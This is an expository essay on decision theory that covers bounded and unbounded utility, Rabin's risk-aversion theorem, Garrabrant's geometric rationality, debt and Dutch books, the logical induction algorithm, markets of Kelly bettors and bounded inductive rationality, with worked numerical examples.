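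A ceiling on utility would stop the escalation, because no bet can triple 30 units if the maximum is 40. The commenter said that the classical foundations of decision theory, including the VNM axioms, already require such a ceiling. This is true if the axioms cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. If utility has no upper limit, some gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The continuity axiom requires some mixture of this gamble and a poor outcome to be as good as a moderate outcome, but any chance of the gamble, however small, makes the mixture infinitely good. Linear and logarithmic utility both violate continuity in this way if sums of money are unlimited.

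Demski was willing to give up continuity and let expected utilities be infinite, using number systems that contain infinities of different sizes. Continuity is also the axiom that money pumps support least. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends pumps for the other three axioms but finds only something close to a pump for continuity.

The commenter replied with a case without uncertainty. A dollar in the bank doubles in value every year, even after allowing for impatience. Withdrawing it after n + 1 years is always better than after n, but never withdrawing it is worth nothing. So every plan is worse than some other plan, and using infinite numbers doesn't make any plan the best. Demski thought that quantities that refer to themselves, such as "one more than you expect this number to be", gave another reason for limits. The two did not reach agreement, and the commenter thought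 a finished theory might not involve utility at all.

### What people actually turn down

Even if utility is a rescaling of money, the rescaling may not describe anyone. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved the theorem behind the example of someone who won't risk $100 to win $105 at any wealth below $350,000. For this person, gaining $105 adds less utility than losing $100 takes away, so the average dollar gained is worth less than 100/105 as much as the average dollar lost. Each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, so a dollar at the top of this $205 range is worth at most about 95% of a dollar at the bottom.

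These small declines compound over the 48 such ranges between $340,000 and $350,000, so the value of an extra dollar must fall by more than 90% over that stretch. This is why the person must also refuse to risk $4,000 for $635,670. Logarithmic utility can't account for the refusals, because under it the value of an extra dollar falls by only 3%. In another of Rabin's examples, someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $125 whenever they have less than $100,000. At $90,000, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $600 or gaining $36 billion.

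Commenters attributed some refusals to the bother of betting, which has no such consequences. If a bet involves $5 worth of trouble, even an expected-money bettor will refuse to risk $100 to win $105, because the average gain is only $2.50. The same bettor will still risk $4,000 to win $635,670. Demski said that ordinary people might overlook gains of about $20 or less, but that professional investors would write a program to accept small favourable bets automatically.

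This explanation can be tested, because people who refuse a single bet because of the trouble should be more willing to accept a hundred at once. A commenter who would have refused to risk $10 for $10.10 thought they might accept such a bundle. But many people are probably cautious even when a bet is no trouble. Giving up independence, which Allais's example violates, is not enough to explain why they refuse small bets, since Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories that do without expected utility.

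### Keeping the logarithm and giving up independence

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who also works on the theory of rational agents, gave up the independence axiom for a different reason. In a series of LessWrong posts in 2022, he defended "geometric rationality", which replaces some of the ordinary averages in decision theory with geometric ones. A geometric average multiplies quantities where an ordinary average adds them, so maximizing it is the same as maximizing the average logarithm.

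Garrabrant's argument for Kelly betting relies on fairness between possible future selves, not on the long run. Suppose someone has $100 and can bet at even money, on either side, on a coin that they think has a 60% chance of heads. Garrabrant imagines two possible future selves, one who sees heads and one who sees tails, and gives each a share of the money equal to its probability. The heads self bets $60 on heads and the tails self bets $40 on tails. The bets partly cancel, leaving $20 on heads, which is the Kelly stake. An expected-money bettor would put all $100 on heads and leave the tails self with nothing. Someone who only wants more money on average has no reason to accept this idea of fairness.

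Kelly betting alone does not violate independence. The conflict appears when Garrabrant applies the same idea to an agent with several sets of goals. If utility function Uᵢ has weight pᵢ, a plan's score is

exp(Σ pᵢ log E[Uᵢ])

The agent works out a plan's expected utility under each function, then takes the geometric average of the results. With a single utility function, this is ordinary expected utility. With two functions of equal weight, the agent ranks each plan by the product of its two expected utilities.

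Garrabrant's example is a married couple treated as one agent. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston. Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, where he would much rather live than in either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. Suppose Alice's utilities are 4 for Atlanta and 1 each for Boston and California, while Bob's are 1 for Atlanta, 5 for Boston and 10 for California.

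| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.6 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Without the California job, the couple would choose Boston. When the job has an 80% chance of coming through, they plan to go to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob already does so well from the plan. This reversal violates independence. Adding the two utilities instead of multiplying them would avoid it, since Boston would then have the higher total in both cases. The couple would also rather toss a fair coin between Atlanta and Boston than choose either city, since the coin gives Alice 2.5 and Bob 3, for a product of 7.5. They therefore rank the gamble above both of its outcomes, which even Demski's narrow reading of the axioms rules out.

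The reversal seems to expose them to a weak money pump. Once the offer has fallen through, a trader could charge them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, which they would have preferred if California had never been a possibility. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they still take account of the California outcome that didn't happen and keep to their original plan. Gustafsson argues that sticking to a plan is not a satisfactory way to escape money pumps. At the least, the couple must turn down a switch that looks better given the outcomes still possible, because of a job that Bob didn't get.

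Commenters suggested ways to keep the independence axiom. Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, though Garrabrant assumes adequate compensation isn't possible. Or the couple could count "Atlanta after a job offer" and "Atlanta without one" as different outcomes, which saves the axiom just as appealing to regret does in Allais's example.

Multiplying utilities also makes the zero point matter. In ordinary expected utility theory, adding 10 to all of Alice's utilities changes nothing. When utilities are multiplied, the same addition gives the California plan with Atlanta a product of 95.1 and the one with Boston a product of 99, so the couple now prefers Boston in both cases and the reversal disappears. Garrabrant acknowledged that he could not say in general where the zero points should come from, and that his posts were a reaction to a flawed theory and did not yet offer a new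 one.

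## What changes when money can run out, and can a market be a reasoner?

The other half of Demski's notes is about debt, which he compares to a "big hack" in a computer program because a creditor can't be sure of collecting it. He thinks an economy can have too little debt or too much. If borrowing is too hard, people who need work and people who need work done may lack the money to pay each other. If anyone can borrow without limit, spending now doesn't reduce what a person can buy later, so everyone should spend wildly.

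Demski's example of a money shortage is the Great Depression, when workers stood idle and essential goods went unsold although the physical resources had not changed. He warned that he had no real training in economics or history and might have the story wrong. A commenter added that wages could have fallen until the remaining money was enough to go round, but workers would not accept fewer dollars, or were not allowed to, even when those dollars bought more than before. The commenter also said that central banks know how to create the missing money, and that the hard part is judging how much to create.

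### Who can afford to keep betting?

Dutch books and money pumps tend to rely on the assumption that everyone can always pay. This assumption matters most when a bettor can keep raising the stakes.

Suppose a gambler bets $1 on a fair coin at even money and doubles the stake after every loss. The first win recovers all the losses plus $1, so a gambler with unlimited credit will almost surely come out ahead. A gambler with $1,023 can cover only ten bets, from $1 up to $512, and loses everything if all ten lose. That happens once in 1,024 attempts on average, and the $1,023 loss cancels the $1 gains from the other 1,023 attempts.

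A small bankroll does not protect an agent from a Dutch book. Someone might be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. If they have only 11 cents, a bookmaker can sell them tickets a tenth of the size, and they will still lose a cent whatever the weather. The small bankroll limits how much they can lose, but it doesn't make their prices consistent.

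The bookmaker's bankroll matters more. If bookmakers could double their stakes forever, they would eventually profit even from someone who correctly prices every toss of a fair coin at 50 cents. Nobody could pass such a test of rationality, so a test that runs over many bets has to limit the bookmaker's losses.

Kelly betting has trouble with debt for a different reason. Zero and negative numbers have no finite logarithm, so the rule can't rank outcomes that leave the bettor owing money. Demski thought the rule might need to be adjusted or abandoned in such cases. One possible adjustment is to measure wealth from the credit limit. A bettor with $1,000 and a firm $500 credit line would then stake a quarter of $1,500 on the triple-or-nothing investment, or $375 instead of $250. This adjustment requires a fixed limit, so it doesn't work with unlimited credit.

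### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) builds a limit on losses into a theory of mathematical uncertainty. A person may reasonably be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although the answer follows from arithmetic. This uncertainty fails the usual Dutch book standard, because a bookmaker who has worked out the digit can profit from it without risk. Only someone who knew every consequence of their beliefs would meet that standard.

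Logical induction replaces this with a weaker standard. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement is worth $1 if true and nothing if false. Each day, a slow process of proof adds theorems to a list, and traders, which are computer programs, place orders that depend on the prices so far. Many statements remain undecided, so a trader's holdings have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every "world", meaning every assignment of truth and falsehood still compatible with the list.

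A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its orders grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50, and as far as the list shows, its shares could still be worthless. After the proof, every share is worth $1, so each new purchase gains the trader 50 cents. The trader's loss never exceeds $49.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

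The lower limit excludes traders that profit only by taking ever larger risks. If a price swings between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader can buy 10 shares at the bottom, sell them at the top, and repeat with 100 shares and then 1,000, making a profit each time. But when it buys the 1,000 shares, it has earned only $22 and is risking $400, and the next batch will risk $4,000. Its possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market. A trader that never holds more than one share does, because it earns 20 cents per swing and never risks more than 40 cents. This is why the prices in a logical inductor must eventually settle down.

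Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such prices exist by giving an algorithm with three parts, called Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

Budgeter keeps a trader from losing more than a budget of b dollars. In each world that is still possible, it compares the day's potential loss with what remains of the budget. If the loss is larger, it multiplies the whole order by

(b + net gains so far) / (loss from today's order)

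and uses the smallest such fraction from any world. For example, a trader with a $10 budget that is down $4 in some world has $6 left there. If its next order would lose $12 in that world and no other world is worse, Budgeter halves the order. It then cancels all the trader's later orders, because the original order would have broken the budget. A trader whose losses always stay below b is unaffected.

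Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader will need, so TradingFirm runs a copy of every efficient trader with every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). Together, the copies can lose at most the sum of b · 2^(−k−b), which is $2. If any trader can exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies can too. A fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, so the firm would also exploit the market.

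MarketMaker therefore only has to stop the firm from exploiting the market. On day n, it searches for prices at which the firm's orders can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Such prices exist because the rules require traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change. If the firm would buy a share at 30 cents and sell it at 70, it does neither at some price in between. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements at once. Over all days the firm gains less than $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

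None of these traders needs to follow Kelly's rule. The trader that bought one share of "1 + 1 = 2" a day succeeded by gaining a constant amount per day, not a constant percentage. A trader's growth rate doesn't matter as long as its losses are limited and its gains are unlimited. As a result, the guarantees hold in the long run, but with poor bounds on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical.

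### Expecting one more than you expect

In the comments on *Weird Things About Money*, Demski gives a self-referential argument for limits on expected values. The argument comes from uncertainty about logic, although the post never mentions logical induction. It uses the quantity "one greater than your expectation for this value". If an agent expects 5, the quantity is 6, and if the agent expects 6, the quantity is 7, so no finite expectation is correct. Demski's infinite utilities don't help, because in the number systems he had in mind an infinite number plus one is a different, larger number.

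A commenter asked whether a limit solves the problem. Suppose the quantity can't exceed 10, and is one more than the agent's expectation unless that would go over 10, in which case it is one less. An expectation of exactly 9 makes the quantity 10, and an expectation slightly above 9 makes it slightly more than 8, so neither expectation is correct. But if the agent can't tell whether its expectation is above 9, and thinks both cases equally likely, the average is about 9. Demski thought it reasonable to accept this small uncertainty about one's own expectations.

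Logical inductors handle similar puzzles in the same way. One example is a series of statements, one for each day n, each true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 80 cents and sell if it were clearly above. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues define expected values only for quantities with known upper and lower limits.

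### A market of Kelly bettors

Kelly's rule does matter in an earlier model that Garrabrant and colleagues cite as closely related to their own. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyzes a betting market in which everyone follows the rule and takes the current price as given.

Let m be the price of a share that pays $1 if some event happens. Bettor i holds a share wᵢ of all the money and gives the event probability pᵢ. If pᵢ is above m, Kelly's formula tells the bettor to spend a fraction (pᵢ − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on shares. If pᵢ is below m, they should stake (m − pᵢ)/m on the other side. In both cases, the bettor's wealth afterwards works out to

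wᵢ · pᵢ/m if the event happens

wᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m) if it does not

Bets only move money around, so everyone's wealth must still add up to 1. Adding up the first line and setting the total to 1 gives

m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The market price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Substituting this into the first line shows that bettor i's new share of the money is wᵢpᵢ divided by the sum of these products for all bettors. If we treat each bettor as a hypothesis and their wealth as its probability, this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

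For example, Dana and Eli have $50 each. Dana gives the event a probability of 0.8 and Eli gives it 0.4, so the price is 60 cents. Dana stakes half her money, $25, and Eli stakes a third of his, $16.67. If the event happens, Dana has $66.67 and Eli has $33.33. If not, she has $25 and he has $75. If it happens and they then bet on a similar event with the same beliefs, the price will be 66.7 cents, although neither has learned anything.

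Bettors who maximize expected money would not produce this result. Dana and Eli would each stake all $50, which puts the price at 50 cents, and one of them would be bankrupt after a single round. The survivor's opinion would be the only one left in the market, even if it later proved wrong. Staking less than the Kelly amount causes a milder problem. If both bet half that amount, the opening price is still 60 cents, but Dana's win brings her only to $58.33 and the next price is 63.3 cents. Demski pointed out to a commenter that wealth then moves too little to match Bayes' rule.

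Beygelzimer and colleagues also compare the market with its best member. They score each forecast by the logarithm of 1/q, where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened, and add up these penalties over all rounds. If L is the market's total and Lᵢ is bettor i's, then for every bettor

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the bettor's starting share of the money. The proof takes one line. Multiplying the wealth changes over all rounds gives bettor i a final share of wᵢ · e^(L − Lᵢ), which can't be more than 1. With 100 bettors who start equal, the market's total penalty exceeds the best bettor's by at most 4.6, whether there are ten rounds or a million. This holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

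In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 Kelly bettors equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs about an event that happened half the time. Over 150 rounds, the price closely tracked the event's frequency so far, although the bettors never changed their beliefs.

Each bettor in this market needs a probability for every event they bet on. Logical induction requires less, since a trader who knows only that two statements are equivalent can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other.

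### One agent as many bettors

If a market of Kelly bettors behaves like one Bayesian reasoner, perhaps we can think of a Bayesian reasoner as a market. Garrabrant develops this idea in *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, the post in which the possible selves who see heads and tails divide $100 into $60 and $40. He adds a friend who also has $100 but gives tails a 90% chance. The friend bets $80 on tails, while Garrabrant bets $20 on heads. A third person, Marge, has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right. Her probability of tails is therefore 65%, and under Kelly's rule she bets $60 on tails, the same as the net bet of the other two.

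After the coin lands heads, Garrabrant has $120, his friend $20 and Marge $140. The evidence also makes Marge trust Garrabrant six times as much as his friend, so in the next round she bets $8 on heads. Garrabrant bets $24 on heads and his friend bets $16 on tails, so their net bet again matches hers. Marge therefore bets as if she were a small market containing her two hypotheses. If everyone staked all their money on the side they thought more likely, the bets would not match in the first round, because Marge would bet $200 on tails while the other two's bets cancelled out.

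In 2021, Demski found a related pattern in a theorem by Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*. The theorem is about a coalition whose members have different goals and beliefs but agree on a Pareto-optimal plan, meaning that no alternative would be better for one member without being worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs. Critch showed that any such coalition acts as if each member had a weight, and chooses whatever gives the highest weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. After each observation it adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, so members who predicted well gain influence. Kelly bettors' wealth changes in the same way, so the members are in effect Kelly-betting their influence.

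Suppose Rita and Greg are sharing a cake and start with equal weights. Each values the whole cake at 30 and half of it at 20. A light will soon turn red or green. Rita is 90% sure of red, and Greg is 90% sure of green. If the light turns red, Bayes' rule raises Rita's weight to 0.9 and lowers Greg's to 0.1. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so she gets it all. If the light turns green, Greg gets the whole cake for the same reason.

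Demski thought that selfish members would not choose to bet by Kelly's rule. A small change in weight often doesn't affect the coalition's plan, but at certain points it changes the plan completely. Selfish bettors would pay attention to those points, which Kelly's rule ignores. He concluded that the members bet for the common good.

A commenter replied, using a similar example of Critch's, that self-interest is enough to explain the agreement. Before the light changes, Rita and Greg each expect 27 from the winner-takes-all plan and 20 from splitting, so both agree to it. If half a cake were worth more than 27, both would prefer to split, and the weighted sum would recommend splitting too. The commenter's explanation seems better, because each member accepts a bad result in a case they consider unlikely in return for a good result in the case they expect.

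This argument for Kelly's rule requires neither logarithmic utility nor a long series of bets. But Demski warned against applying it to money, which people spend to get things done, unlike this kind of influence. He compared the weights to prices or exchange rates, which determine how the coalition trades one member's goals against another's, whereas money is one of the things people trade.

### Paying for the right to decide

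Kelly markets and logical inductors produce probabilities, but an agent also has to act, and it usually learns only the reward from the action it chose. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe how an agent with limited computing power could learn to choose well over a long series of decisions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent considers many hypotheses, each a program that recommends an option and estimates the reward for taking it.

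One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that starts with 1, promises 0.9 and earns 0.5 has 0.6 left, so it can bid at most 0.6 in the next auction, even if it promises 0.9 again. Small allowances let hypotheses that have lost most of their wealth bid again, so that the agent doesn't dismiss a good one forever after a run of bad luck.

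The budget also limits how much the agent can overestimate its rewards. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of its reward, so its total estimates can exceed its total rewards by at most the allowances it has paid out. If the average allowance per round shrinks toward zero, so does any average overestimate.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent rational if it meets two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and the rewards from those tests must fall short of the hypothesis's promises by a total that grows without limit.

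Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known sum or a reward of 0 or 1, set by a remote binary digit of π that is too hard to compute. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly that amount. Because that promise always holds, the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the sum. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits behave like coin flips, it earns 0.5 on average when the agent tests it, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 as well. The same is true of promises closer to 0.5. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn what it estimates. To do that, it must almost always take the digit when the known sum is below 0.5 and the sum when it is above 0.5.

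So the agent learns to value an unpredictable reward at its average. But this doesn't support valuing money linearly, because the rewards already measure what the agent wants and can't exceed 1.

The same conditions also determine what a bounded agent learns to do in a choice that a perfect reasoner cannot make consistently. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, faced with this choice, takes the certain 1/2, and otherwise pays nothing. An agent that knew which option it would take would prefer the other one, but a bounded agent need not know its choice in advance. A hypothesis that recommends the certain payment and predicts a payoff of 1/2 is correct every time the agent follows it, while taking the other option always pays nothing, so the agent learns to take the 1/2 almost every time.
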